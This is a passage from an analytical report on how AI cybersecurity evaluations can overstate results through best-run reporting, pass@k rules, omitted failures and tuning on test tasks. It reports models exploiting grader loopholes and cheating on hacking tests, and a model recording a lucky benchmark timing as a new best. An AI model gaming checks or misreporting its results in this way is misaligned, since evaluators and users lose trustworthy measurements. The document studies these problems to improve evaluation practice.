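Mythos Preview captured 8% more flags than GPT-5.5 but had 31% more intended successes. It captured about six times as many flags as Opus 4.6 but had more than ten times as many intended successes. GLM-5.1 and Opus 4.7 rank in opposite order on the two measures, although their counts are too small to mean much.

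Wang and colleagues read the runs to see why the counts differed. Usually, while studying the intended flaw, the agent had noticed a nearby one that was easier to exploit. Less often, it had decided that the intended flaw was unusable and looked for another. Both require skill, and Wang and colleagues treat the extra flags as an important sign of capability. But the software was old, so the agents may have remembered some of its other flaws from training. The right count is 226 for a claim about breaking into these targets by any route, and 157 for a claim about exploiting a given flaw.

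Mythos Preview's figure of 157 depends on an AI judge that makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested two AI judges against human labels on 58 runs. The one based on GPT-5.5 agreed with the humans every time. The one based on Claude Opus 4.6 made two errors, accepting two of the 28 runs that humans rejected. In both, the exploit was for an unrelated bug. For most models, both judges scored each run and humans settled disagreements, but only the Claude judge scored the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 runs. At its measured error rate, the true figure for Mythos Preview would be about 152, still far ahead of GPT-5.5.

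A stricter check can also undercount successes. CyberGym gives agents descriptions of 1,507 old vulnerabilities, asks them to produce a crash, and counts the crash only if it doesn't also happen on the patched version. According to Anthropic, as cited by Epoch AI, frontier models produce a crash more than 95% of the time if any bug counts. About 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the bug, and the prompt doesn't make it very clear that the crash must come from the bug described. Some failures may therefore come from agents that solved the task as they understood it.

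### False alarms in whole projects

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI and conventional detectors on 24 open-source projects or parts of projects. On the C and C++ code, 9% of the warnings from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, were false when it ran on GPT-5.4, compared with 74% for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two specialised detectors, RepoAudit and KNighter, had false-warning rates above 95% even with GPT-5.4, so the scaffold made a large difference. The rate for CodeQL, a conventional tool, was 86%.

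The 9% figure comes from only 22 warnings, two of which were false. Codex also did the labelling for the whole study, including for its own warnings. Li and colleagues checked 621 labels by hand and found 94% correct. Their sampling rule should have covered all 22 of Codex's warnings, so the check would probably have revealed a strong bias in its favour.

Of 155 known Java vulnerabilities, Claude Code found 127 and Codex found 99, so Claude Code did better if only finds count. But it also produced 255 warnings that matched no known vulnerability, compared with 93 from Codex. Some of these warnings may be real flaws that nobody had catalogued, but a user would have to check them all to find out.

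Newer systems can do much better than these models, as the 94.2% confirmation rate in Anthropic's open-source programme suggests. Epoch AI attributes Mythos Preview's low false-positive rate partly to its skill at writing exploits, which lets it test whether a suspected flaw is real.

An AI agent can also filter the warnings. Xiong and Zhang tried this on the OWASP Benchmark, a collection of small Java test programs. Four conventional tools together had flagged 98.3% of the programs that contained no vulnerability. The best agent, Claude Sonnet 4 in the SWE-agent scaffold, reduced this to 6.3%.

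Filters can also throw out real vulnerabilities. On a sample of 50 warnings from real Java projects, GPT-5 in the OpenHands scaffold dismissed 93% of the false warnings but also about two-thirds of the real ones. The table shows what would happen to ten of Heelan's o3 runs if three of these filters performed as well on o3's reports as they did in Xiong and Zhang's tests.

| Filter | Real reports kept | False reports kept | Chance of a find in ten runs | Expected false reports |
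| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 100% | 57% | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, SWE-agent (C and C++ test) | 96% | 5% | 55% | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, OpenHands (Java test) | 89% | 32% | 52% | 0.9 |
| GPT-5, OpenHands (Java test) | 33% | 7% | 24% | 0.2 |

The first filter is close to ideal, but it was tested on only 50 warnings. The calculation also assumes that a filter's errors are independent from one report to the next. In practice, a filter that wrongly dismisses a flaw once will probably dismiss it again, so extra runs are unlikely to help.

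### More attempts at a flawed grader

Automatic graders have loopholes, and an agent that makes more attempts is more likely to hit one. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) describes CAISI's search through its old test records for cases where a model had exploited a gap between what a task was supposed to measure and how it worked in practice. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known web vulnerabilities, at least 4.8% of runs succeeded this way. Some agents overwhelmed the server with traffic instead of exploiting the vulnerability. The rates on two other benchmarks were 0.3% or lower.

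A score can be invalid even if the agent did not mean to break a rule. CAISI's *Background* argues that a score's validity depends on what the evaluator intended, whatever the model understood.

The loopholes were concentrated in a few of the 15 tasks, and several models found the same ones. Suppose that three tasks accounted for all of the 4.8%, and that the agent had a 24% chance per run of using the loophole in each. A single run per task would add 4.8 points to the benchmark score. With ten runs per task, the agent would have about a 94% chance of using each loophole at least once, which could add 19 points if it couldn't solve those tasks legitimately.

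Hard tasks are the most vulnerable to false passes. If an agent has a 0.1% chance per run of solving a task properly and a 1% chance of triggering a false pass, its first pass will be false about 91% of the time. Allowing many attempts also makes the most difference on hard tasks. When a task is impossible, every pass is false. CAISI cites researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic who made impossible versions of common benchmarks and found that some leading models cheated in most cases.

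Newer models still try to cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked had tried to in some of its hacking tests, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts GPT-5.4's rate of attempts at 14.1%. Many of these attempts would have failed. AISI reviews the records by hand and knows of no successful cheating in the results it has published. It can't rely on the models to report their own cheating, because when asked about it, they described it as wrong less than half the time.

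*CVE-Bench v2.0* reports that agents' success rates fell after the benchmark's developers closed loopholes in its grader. Abdelnabi and colleagues think security tests will always be especially prone to such loopholes, because finding a hole in the grader takes the same skill as finding one in the target. They suggest paying for an agent to attack the test deliberately, up to a fixed budget such as $10,000. If the attack fails, they would trust results that cost less than that to produce. By that standard, a grader that has withstood only a $100 attack offers little assurance about a campaign that spends $10,000 on repeated attempts.

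## Reporting the best run

Even with a perfect grader, an evaluator who has run a system many times has to decide which result to publish. The invented agent from the first section made ten runs at each of 20 tasks. Those runs can be grouped into ten passes, each with one run at every task. The average pass solves 20% of the tasks, and the best of the ten would solve about 29%. The agent solves 60% of the tasks at least once, which is its pass@10 score.

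The 60% from pass@10 is the highest number, but the 29% is more misleading. The evaluator can declare pass@10 beforehand and apply it to every task, so readers know that the agent had ten tries at each. The evaluator gets the 29% by picking the best run after seeing all ten scores. Readers would take it for the share of tasks the agent solves in one try, which is 20%.

### How much luck the best score contains

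Suppose an evaluator makes m passes with the same configuration. Each score is the true success rate μ plus a random error, so choosing the highest score means choosing the luckiest error. If F(x) is the probability that one pass scores x or less, the probability that all m passes do is F(x)^m. For errors that follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average of the highest score is

expected best score ≈ μ + c_m × σ

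The multiplier c_m depends only on the number of passes. It is 0.56 for two passes, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100.

The error σ depends on the tasks. If the agent solves task i with probability p_i, and there are n tasks with independent results, then

σ = √(Σ p_i(1 − p_i)) / n

With 40 tasks that the agent solves half the time, the sum is 10 and σ is 7.9 percentage points. That gives:

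| Passes | Expected best score |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 54% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 100 | 70% |

A single pass has a 13% chance of scoring 60% or more. With ten passes, the chance that at least one does so is 76%. The agent is no better in the best pass than in the others, and if the evaluator ran the agent again, its expected score would be 50%. Using more tasks reduces the problem, and with 400 tasks of the same kind, the best of ten passes would average 54%.

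The effect disappears if the agent always solves 20 of the 40 tasks and never solves the other 20. Every p_i(1 − p_i) is then zero, every pass scores 50%, and so does the best of 100. An outsider therefore can't tell from a 50% average how much luck could add to the best pass. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that this OpenAI model averaged 100% on vulnerability research challenges and 52% on challenges about evading detection. The 100% average leaves no room for a lucky pass. On the evasion challenges, picking the best pass could add several points, or nothing if the model solves the same challenges every time.

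### Testing 27 variants

The effect has been easiest to measure outside security. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the site turns the votes into scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the site let some developers test several variants of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4.

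To see how much scores vary by chance, the researchers submitted two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. If those margins are the usual 95% intervals, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points too high.

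The gain is harder to interpret with real variants because they differ from one another. Two versions of a larger Aya model scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine other models scored between them. A developer who published the higher score might have found a better model, had a lucky result, or both. Only new votes on the chosen version could show how much of the gain was luck.

The paper's simulation is less useful because Singh and colleagues describe its result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. They also acknowledge that several of them work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. But the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on the simulation, and a security evaluator could do the same by running one configuration twice and publishing both scores.

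### A model that kept its luckiest measurement

AI agents can make this kind of selection themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes how a user asked the model to make some code run faster. The model finished by running about 160 more experiments, rerunning identical code in search of a favourable time. In its notes, it put the stable median at about 7.58 microseconds and described the method as "same code, lucky measurement", but it still recorded a time of 7.473 microseconds as "NEW BEST".

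That time was about two standard deviations better than usual. If the timings follow a bell curve, about one run in 44 will be at least that good by chance, so 160 runs should produce three or four of them. The "new best" was 1.4% below the median, even though the code was no faster than before.

This was a performance task, not a search for bugs. Anthropic chose it to illustrate the model's shortcomings compared with human researchers, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But a team that lets an agent run its experiments and reads only its final report could publish a lucky result without knowing that the agent had selected it.

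### The $50 bug

Reporting the best run can also make a discovery look cheap. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The bug let an attacker crash a machine over the network. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the run that found the bug cost under $50.

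That run was one of about 1,000, which together cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The researchers asked each agent to focus on a different file, starting with the files the model considered most likely to contain bugs. Carlini and colleagues published both costs and warned that the single run's cost "only makes sense with full hindsight" because nobody can know in advance which run will succeed.

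| What the figure covers | Cost |
| --- | --- |
| The run that found the main bug | under $50 |
| An average run | under $20 |
| The whole search | under $20,000 |
| Each finding, if there were about 40 | under $500 |

Anyone planning a similar search would need to budget for the whole search. The cost per finding is a reasonable measure of value for money, although the main bug was the most serious finding and the others were presumably worth less. The $50 is closest to what it would cost to find the bug if someone already knew which file to examine, assuming another run on that file would succeed.

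An online article, *Claude Mythos*, reports only the lowest figure. Its subtitle is "The $50 Discovery That Changed Cybersecurity Economics", and it mentions neither the 1,000 runs nor the $20,000. It also describes a bug in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, but doesn't say how much it cost to find. Anthropic had published only the cost of the whole FFmpeg search, about $10,000 for several hundred runs.

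One article doesn't show how common this mistake was. The article's main argument, that AI has made serious bugs much cheaper to find, may well hold even if finding one costs $20,000. But a reader who thought it cost $50 could be wrong by a factor of 400.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, counted every run when they calculated costs. They ran an agent based on GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. The runs cost $1.22 each on average, and the agent found exploitable flaws in two contracts. They divided the full bill of $3,476 by two, for a cost of $1,738 per flaw. Counting only the successful runs would have put the cost at about a dollar. In simulation, the exploits earned an average of $1,847 each, so the profit was $109 per flaw. Ignoring the failed runs would have made the profit look like more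 than $1,800.

The cost per success is roughly the cost per run divided by the success rate, so leaving out failed runs understates it most when success is rare. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) includes tests by Irregular in which GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded in 80% of runs on vulnerability research challenges. Irregular divided the total cost by the number of successful runs to get $5.90 per success. Leaving out the failed runs would have lowered that figure by only about a fifth.

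### Declared rules that count the best attempt

A best-of rule can be appropriate if the evaluator declares it and applies it to every task. Xiao and colleagues used Best@8 to score SCONE-bench, a benchmark of 405 smart contracts that real attackers had exploited. Best@8 gives the agent eight runs at each contract and counts the best. This suits the threat they were studying, because an attacker could try eight exploits on a private copy of the blockchain, then use only the most profitable one.

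The rule hides how often the agent succeeded, because one success in eight runs counts the same as eight successes. It also hides how much the amounts varied. Three models together produced exploits worth up to $4.6 million on contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. With three models and eight runs each, the figure for one contract could reflect up to 24 attempts.

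Two contracts accounted for 92% of the money. On one of them, GPT-5 took $1.12 million in simulation and Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, about 95% of Opus 4.5's $3.7 million total across all the contracts. The total doesn't show whether most of the eight runs on that contract earned millions or only one did.

Cheng and colleagues used Best@8 again in May 2026, on 12 newer contracts. Mythos Preview earned $35 million in simulation, about 75% more than the next model, largely because it was the only one to exploit all 12. Every other model failed all eight runs on one contract, makina. But a model with a 5% chance of success per run would still fail all eight about two-thirds of the time, so these failures are weak evidence that the other models can't exploit it.

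Counting the best attempt sometimes changes very little. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview achieved the highest level of control on 21 of 41 flaws. That count combines two versions of the test, each with three runs per flaw. With the same scaffold, no other tested model reached that level in either version, so the extra chances can't explain Mythos Preview's lead.

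### OpenAI's pass@12

OpenAI tests its models on capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises in which the model has to obtain a hidden flag. In the GPT-5.2-Codex addendum, OpenAI says it makes 16 runs, or "rollouts", at each challenge, "recording the pass@12 metric over the best set of rollouts". Its August 2025 system card for GPT-5 has the same wording.

OpenAI doesn't explain what "best set" means. Ordinary pass@12 averages over every group of 12 from the 16 runs. If OpenAI instead picked the best 12, a challenge would count as solved whenever any of the 16 runs succeeded, which would make the score the same as pass@16. The table compares these readings for a single challenge.

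| Successes in 16 runs | pass@1 | Ordinary pass@12 | Best 12 of 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 6% | 75% | 100% |
| 2 | 13% | 95% | 100% |
| 3 | 19% | 99% | 100% |
| 8 | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The ambiguity makes a noticeable difference only for challenges that the model solved once or twice. The choice of pass@12 over pass@1 makes a much bigger one. (A third possibility is that OpenAI ran several sets and kept the highest-scoring one, which would be selection after the fact, but it mentions only one set of 16 runs.)

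OpenAI scores CVE-Bench by pass@1 to measure how consistently a model finds flaws. Consistency matters because an attacker who needs many tries spends more and is easier to detect. In OpenAI's simulated networks, however, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds in at least one of 16 runs. A model with a 4% chance of success per run would pass about half the time, so luck may partly explain why GPT-5.2-Codex failed two scenarios that the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had passed.

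ChatGPT agent, an earlier OpenAI system, failed one scenario in all 16 of its original runs. For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI tested it again with 30 runs, and it succeeded once. OpenAI attributed the better result to the larger number of runs.

The choice of k can also change which model ranks first. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.5 had the highest pass@5 of any model it had tested on expert-level hacking tasks, at 90.5%. GPT-5.5 came second by pass@1, at 66.7%. OpenAI published both results, but a company could accurately report the pass@5 result and leave out the less flattering pass@1 result.

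For some safety decisions, the best run is the right one to examine. The GPT-5.5 card describes an open-ended search for flaws in browsers and other hardened software, in which the "strongest runs" produced credible leads. The card doesn't give the number of runs, so readers can't tell how often the model does this well. But it does report that the model never produced a complete working exploit against a real target on its own, and OpenAI treats this as evidence that GPT-5.5 had not reached the company's highest risk level. If even the best run falls short, that is stronger evidence of a limit than a failure in an average run, and the evidence gets stronger as the number of runs grows.

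A scoring rule stated in a system card helps only readers who see the card. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported that capture-the-flag results had improved from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, without mentioning pass@12 in that passage. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) repeated the figures as plain scores. Epoch AI, which collected the results from OpenAI's system cards, lists the pass@12 rule for GPT-5 and later models.

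If both models had the same challenges and the same rule, the comparison between them is fair, and the improvement is large. But ordinary pass@12 can be up to 12 times as high as pass@1, so GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 76% could correspond to a single-run success rate anywhere from about 6% to 76%.

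## Leaving out failed runs, targets and configurations

A reader who knows that a model had 12 tries at each task can put limits on its single-run success rate, but not if the team left some of its work out of the report. The denominator of the success rate is everything the team tried, including the failures, and a report can omit parts of it at four levels.

| What the report leaves out | Claim this distorts | Usual direction |
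| --- | --- | --- |
| Failed runs | How often one run succeeds, and what each find costs | Success rate too high, cost too low |
| Programs searched without result | How much the system will find in new software | Too high |
| Configurations tried and dropped | How good the published configuration is, and whether it beats a rival | Too high |
| Studies never published | What AI systems in general can do | Probably too high |

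### What goes missing at each level

Leaving out failed runs raises an agent's reported success rate without making the agent any better. The invented agent from the first section succeeded in 40 of 200 runs, or 20%. If 50 of its failures were time-outs and the team dropped them, the reported rate would rise to 27% (40 of 150).

Dropping a failed run is right if the network went down but wrong if the agent got stuck. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* states that the researchers repeated any run that hit a rate limit or produced no report. Repeating a run after a rate limit is fair because the agent never had a proper try. But a missing report could be the agent's own failure, in which case the repeat gives it a second chance. Because the paper discloses the rule, readers can judge this for themselves.

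**Targets.** *OpenAnt* (2026), which describes an AI system for finding vulnerabilities, includes the projects where it found little. These are five of its eight targets:

| Project | Functions in the code | Confirmed findings | Reproduced automatically |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| n8n | 16,009 | 62 | 49 |
| OpenSSL | 15,232 | 3 | 1 |
| Rails | 13,818 | 2 | 1 |
| Flowise | 3,564 | 85 | 64 |
| eShopOnWeb | 999 | 3 | 3 |

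Flowise and n8n account for 113 of the 144 findings that the system reproduced across all eight projects. Reporting only those two would give a rate of about 7.5 confirmed findings per 1,000 functions. The rate was under 0.2 in OpenSSL and Rails, which are older and more heavily studied. That may be because they contain fewer bugs, rather than because the system worked badly there, but people who maintain mature software would want to know either way. In a more extreme case, Li and colleagues found that the specialised detector KNighter, when run on OpenAI's o3-mini, produced warnings for only one part of the code they tested, Linux's network drivers.

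A study can report how many targets it scanned and still have no success rate. In *Antiproof*, Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues (2026) scanned 50 widely used systems and generated 510 automatic proofs that a flaw was exploitable. They had time to select only 100 findings for manual review, and 12 had CVEs at publication. Neither 12 out of 510 nor 12 out of 100 measures how often their system is right, because most findings had no manual review and CVEs take time to be assigned.

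**Configurations.** A team that tries ten prompts and publishes only the best result is reporting a lucky score, much as if it had published only its best run. It also hides how much the result depends on the prompt. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) points out that such choices often leave no trace. A paper may give results for one model without mentioning that the researchers also tested two others.

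Researchers whose study finds nothing may never write it up. Psychologists call this the file-drawer problem. It could make a whole field look more successful than it is, even if every published paper is accurate. Vaccaro cites evidence from psychology that studies with a publicly registered plan report smaller effects and more null results than other studies.

In security, some unpublished results are successes. *MobileCybench* (2026) lists 23 previously unreported findings but calls that a minimum, because the researchers left out any they had not packaged as a test. Companies also have reasons to fix flaws in their own products quietly. Leaving results unpublished probably makes AI look better than it is, but these missing successes make that less certain than at the other three levels.

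### One agent, three scores

XBOW, a security company, published a set of 104 web-hacking challenges that other developers use to test their agents. 0sec's *the XBOW benchmark methodology and verification* gives three scores for an agent called pwnkit. 0sec makes pwnkit, so the scores are useful here only as an example of how one agent's score can vary.

| Score | Calculation | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
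| 43.3% | 45 of 104 | All the challenges, as XBOW published them |
| 69.2% | 45 of 65 | Only the challenges that would start |
| 87.5% | 91 of 104 | A repaired set, counting any success in 74 batches of runs |

The first two scores come from the same 45 solves. In April 2026, 0sec could not build 39 of the challenges, nearly always because they tried to download old Debian Linux packages from an address that no longer had them. The 43.3% score counts those 39 as failures, and the 69.2% score leaves them out.

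Neither figure is a good estimate of what the agent would have scored if everything had worked. It would have scored 43.3% if it had failed all 39 broken challenges and 80.8% if it had solved them all, so the answer lies between those. Using 69.2% as the estimate means assuming that the broken challenges were about as hard as the others, but they weren't a random sample. Of the 39, 23 used an old version of Python, and many of those tested the same kind of web flaw.

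For the 87.5% result, every challenge could now be built, the agent had many more tries, and 0sec varied the configuration between batches. One batch targeted challenges that the agent had solved on the original set but had not yet tried on the repaired one. Some batches covered only a few challenges, so the number of tries per challenge isn't 74, and no one can calculate a single-run success rate from the total. Only a single pass over the repaired set could show how much of the improvement came from the repairs.

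0sec's records also show how a single configuration's score can mislead. On 14 hard challenges, it tried several configurations with one run per challenge each time. The plain configuration solved four, then three when 0sec repeated it. Two configurations with extra layers to remove false positives solved none. If a company published the plain configuration's solve rate next to the filtered configuration's false-positive rate, it would be describing an agent that doesn't exist. (0sec warns that one run per challenge gives only a rough indication.)

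An earlier version of the post, pwnkit's *how to read an ai pentest benchmark leaderboard* (2026), includes a ninth result in this comparison, a first try at one configuration that solved only one of the 14. The later version drops that result and keeps the second try, which solved two. The text of both versions mentions eight runs, so the change may have been simple tidying, and it doesn't affect 0sec's conclusions. But it removed the lower of two results for the same configuration, and someone who read only the later version would have no reason to suspect that.

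Leaving out failed runs can also make an agent look worse. In one tally, 0sec counted only batches that had finished without an error and found that the agent had solved 22 challenges without the source code. Many of the other batches had saved valid results before failing, and including those results raised the count to 74. 0sec had previously published a count of 91 for this kind of test but could no longer reconstruct it from the files it still had.

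0sec may have missed a similar mistake in another result. Three configurations solved none of 19 challenges, five of which were included as a sanity check. 0sec took this as strong evidence that the challenges were hard, but if the agent normally solves those five, its failure on all of them suggests that the setup was broken. On the same day, the agent solved four of the 14 hard challenges in a single batch.

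### Many defensible choices, one published result

Researchers can leave out failed runs, targets or configurations without intending to deceive anyone. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) introduced the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the many decisions researchers make while collecting and analysing data. Often several options are reasonable, and researchers who want a result tend to choose one that produces it and sincerely believe it was the best choice.

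To show how far selective reporting can mislead, researchers ran a real experiment in which students listened to a song and then gave their birth dates. The first account reported that students who heard the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than those who heard another song, a statistically significant difference. It left out a third song, most of the questions the students answered, and the fact that the researchers had checked the results after every ten or so participants. It also gave only the result adjusted for the age of each student's father. Without that adjustment, the difference was smaller and not significant.

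"False-Positive Psychology" simulated 15,000 experiments in which there was no real effect. A standard test should wrongly find an effect 5% of the time. Choosing between two outcome measures raised this false positive rate to 9.5%, and choosing whether to drop one of three experimental conditions raised it to 12.6%. When researchers could make both choices and also decide when to stop collecting data and whether to adjust the analysis, the rate rose to 60.7%.

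Each of these choices has an equivalent in a vulnerability study:

| Choice in a psychology experiment | Equivalent in a vulnerability study |
| --- | --- |
| Which outcome to report | Crashes, captured flags, confirmed flaws or CVEs |
| When to stop collecting data | Whether to end the search after a good find or extend it after a bad week |
| Which observations to exclude | Whether to drop time-outs, refusals and broken tasks |
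| Which conditions to report | Which models, prompts, scaffolds and target programs to mention |
| Which variables to adjust for | Whether to set aside flaws that the model may have seen in training |

The outcome measure alone can make a large difference, as the two ways of counting successes on ExploitGym showed.

A team can have this problem even if it analyses its data only once. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that the problem arises if different data would have led the researchers to a different, equally reasonable analysis. They think this is much more common than "fishing", where someone runs many analyses and reports the best.

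Suppose an agent finds five bugs in a large collection of programs, and four are in networking software. The team reports that its agent is especially good at networking code. It looked at only one pattern and reported it honestly, but it chose that pattern after seeing the bugs, so the other patterns it could have reported also matter. If there were four equally common types of program and the bugs fell among them at random, the chance of at least four landing in networking would be 1.6%. The team would have made the same claim about any of the other three types, so the relevant chance is 6%. If it could just as easily have grouped the programs by language or by age, again with four groups each, the chance would be about 18%.

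Selective reporting is easier in AI experiments than in psychology because testing another configuration may cost only a few cents, while psychologists have to recruit and pay more people. Vaccaro tested whether a number shown to language models sways their later estimates, using 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other settings. Depending on the combination, the models showed a strong effect, no effect or the reverse effect. A researcher could pick three models that agreed and present them as evidence that the result was robust. The experiment studied behaviour rather than security, and Vaccaro considers ordinary AI benchmarks less vulnerable to selective reporting because their tasks and scoring are fixed. That should help with a benchmark like ExploitGym, but less with an open-ended search for bugs, which has no fixed set of tasks.

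Gelman and Loken note that flexible choices matter much less when real differences are large and measurements are precise. No plausible choice about time-outs would close a gap like the 181 exploits to two in Anthropic's Firefox experiment, but such a choice could account for a difference between 12 finds and 10.

### How often researchers leave things out

*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on failed runs. It examined how 50 popular code repositories for training and testing AI models and agents handle runs that fail, crash or get skipped. None showed the number of such runs next to the main score.

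| What the software does with these failures | Entries |
| --- | --- |
| Drops them without a visible count | 31 |
| Absorbs them into the score | 11 |
| Logs them somewhere, but not next to the score | 9 |

(The entries add up to 51 because one repository handles failures differently in different tests.) Dropping failures tends to raise a score, while absorbing them into the score can lower it if the software counts them as zeros, so the errors don't all favour the model. The audit covers the software's default behaviour, and careful researchers can still count the failures themselves.

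In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) checked what benchmark papers report. They chose papers on eight well-known agent benchmarks and four older benchmarks without agents. One auditor scored each paper and its code repository 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of five kinds of disclosure: the exact benchmark, the scaffold and test environment, the model settings, the cost, and a breakdown of failures.

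The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the older ones 0.66. None of the eight agent papers gave the cost of running the models, and only one had a full breakdown of failures, compared with two of the four older ones. The scaffold item, which doesn't apply to the older benchmarks, slightly raises the agent average, which would be 0.36 without it. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the item lowers the average.

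The audit of 12 benchmarks found omissions but no false statements. The audit is small, a second auditor might have scored some items differently, and none of the benchmarks is about finding vulnerabilities. It covers only the papers that introduced the benchmarks, and later papers that use them may disclose more or less.

In *Chasing Shadows*, a paper for the 2026 NDSS security conference, Evertz, Risse and colleagues reviewed all 72 security papers centred on language models that eight leading security and software-engineering conferences published in 2023 and 2024. Two of the 15 reviewers independently checked each paper for nine common pitfalls, then discussed their disagreements.

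Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that the reviewers found. The most common was failing to identify the exact model, which affected 73.6% of papers throughout and another 12.5% in part, and none of those papers acknowledged it. Results can differ greatly between versions of a model. When Evertz and colleagues repeated an experiment on detecting hate speech with three versions of GPT-4, the share of hateful posts detected ranged from 41% to 82%.

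These rates show that omitting basic details was normal in peer-reviewed security research, at least in 2023 and 2024. Unreported runs were not one of the nine pitfalls, so the rates don't measure how many vulnerability papers hide failures.

Readers often can't fill the gaps by repeating the work either. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (Chen, 2026) found 104 papers that used AI to reproduce or confirm known vulnerabilities. Only 59 had code or data that anyone could still download. Of 18 that Chen tried to run, ten worked as supplied and one more worked after minor repairs.

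### When a list of confirmed bugs is enough

Leaving out failed attempts does not weaken the claim that a confirmed bug exists, or the claim that AI can find vulnerabilities at all. For example, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) reviewed the published evidence in *SoK* and concluded that by October 2025, AI agents had found, confirmed and patched vulnerabilities in real software without human intervention.

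A team can publish how many runs it made, which programs it searched and which configurations it tried, even if nobody knows how many flaws the software contains. Without that total, the team can't calculate the share of flaws its system found. Lbath and colleagues couldn't check which flaws a system had missed, so they rated systems by the share of reported findings that were correct.

A list of confirmed bugs can't show that a model finds bugs reliably if it leaves out the runs, targets and configurations that failed. Suppose two systems each find 20 confirmed bugs, one after searching 25 programs and the other after searching 2,500. Their published lists could be identical, although a user should expect very different results from the two systems. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* similarly criticized Anthropic's early announcements of thousands of bugs as a "highlight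 reel" that lacked the rate of false alarms.

Lists are also weak evidence that one system is better than another. In an online discussion, Fort argued for the security company AISLE, saying that AISLE outranked Anthropic in four of the eight categories on a tracker run by UC Berkeley, including the total number of zero-days with CVEs. Fort considers CVEs the only reliable way to track such finds, and outsiders can check them. But the total also depends on how much code each company searched, how much it spent, and how quickly its reports turned into CVEs. Under 5% of the findings that Anthropic had reported to maintainers by November 2026 had CVE records, so a ranking by CVEs would leave out most of them.

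Fort also says that AISLE can find new flaws in code that Mythos has already searched. This is better evidence, because both systems worked on the same code, but the second system to search has an advantage. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, reports that different models find different shares of the bugs in the same target. Suppose two equally good systems each independently find 60 of 100 bugs. Whichever goes second will find about 24 that the first missed. To show that AISLE's system is better, someone would also have to run Mythos with the same budget on code that AISLE had already searched, and count what it found.

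## Tuning the scaffold on the tasks used for scoring

A team can report every run, target and configuration and still overstate its agent's skill if it tuned the agent on the same tasks it later used for scoring. Much of the final score may then come from overfitting.

### The tuning loop

Teams usually improve an agent by running it on a set of tasks, reading the records of the failed runs, changing the prompt or the tools to fix what went wrong, and running it again. When the score stops rising, they publish the last one. This is a good way to build an agent, but the last score is not a reliable measure of its skill because the team tuned the agent on the same tasks.

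Part of the rise can be luck. The invented agent from the first section solves 20% of its 20 tasks in an average pass. Suppose the team makes a change to the prompt that has no effect, reruns only the tasks that the agent failed, and keeps the earlier successes. The score will rise to 27% on average, and to 36% after four such changes. Without noticing, the team has switched from pass@1 to pass@5. Rerunning every task each time avoids this, but a team that keeps a change whenever the score goes up will still keep some changes that were only lucky.

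Another part can be real improvement that doesn't carry over to other software. The invented agent never solves eight of its tasks. Suppose one of them is a missing permission check, and the team adds a sentence telling the agent to check that every delete function verifies who owns the item. The advice is sensible, but the team chose it from hundreds of sensible options because it knew the answer. Eight such sentences, one for each unsolved task, could add 40 points to the score. If each of those eight types of flaw makes up 1% of the flaws in other software, the same sentences would add at most 8 points there.

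### General repairs and leaked answers

Some changes fix a fault in the test or the scaffold, and others tell the agent something about particular answers.

| Change after reading a failed run | Will it help on other software? |
| --- | --- |
| Install a missing compiler | Yes |
| Lengthen a time limit that cut off slow builds | Yes, if users allow the same time |
| Explain how to build and test each project | Only if users write the same explanation for their own projects |
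| Add a reminder about a type of flaw that is in the test | Only where that type occurs |
| Name the file or function that contains the flaw | No |

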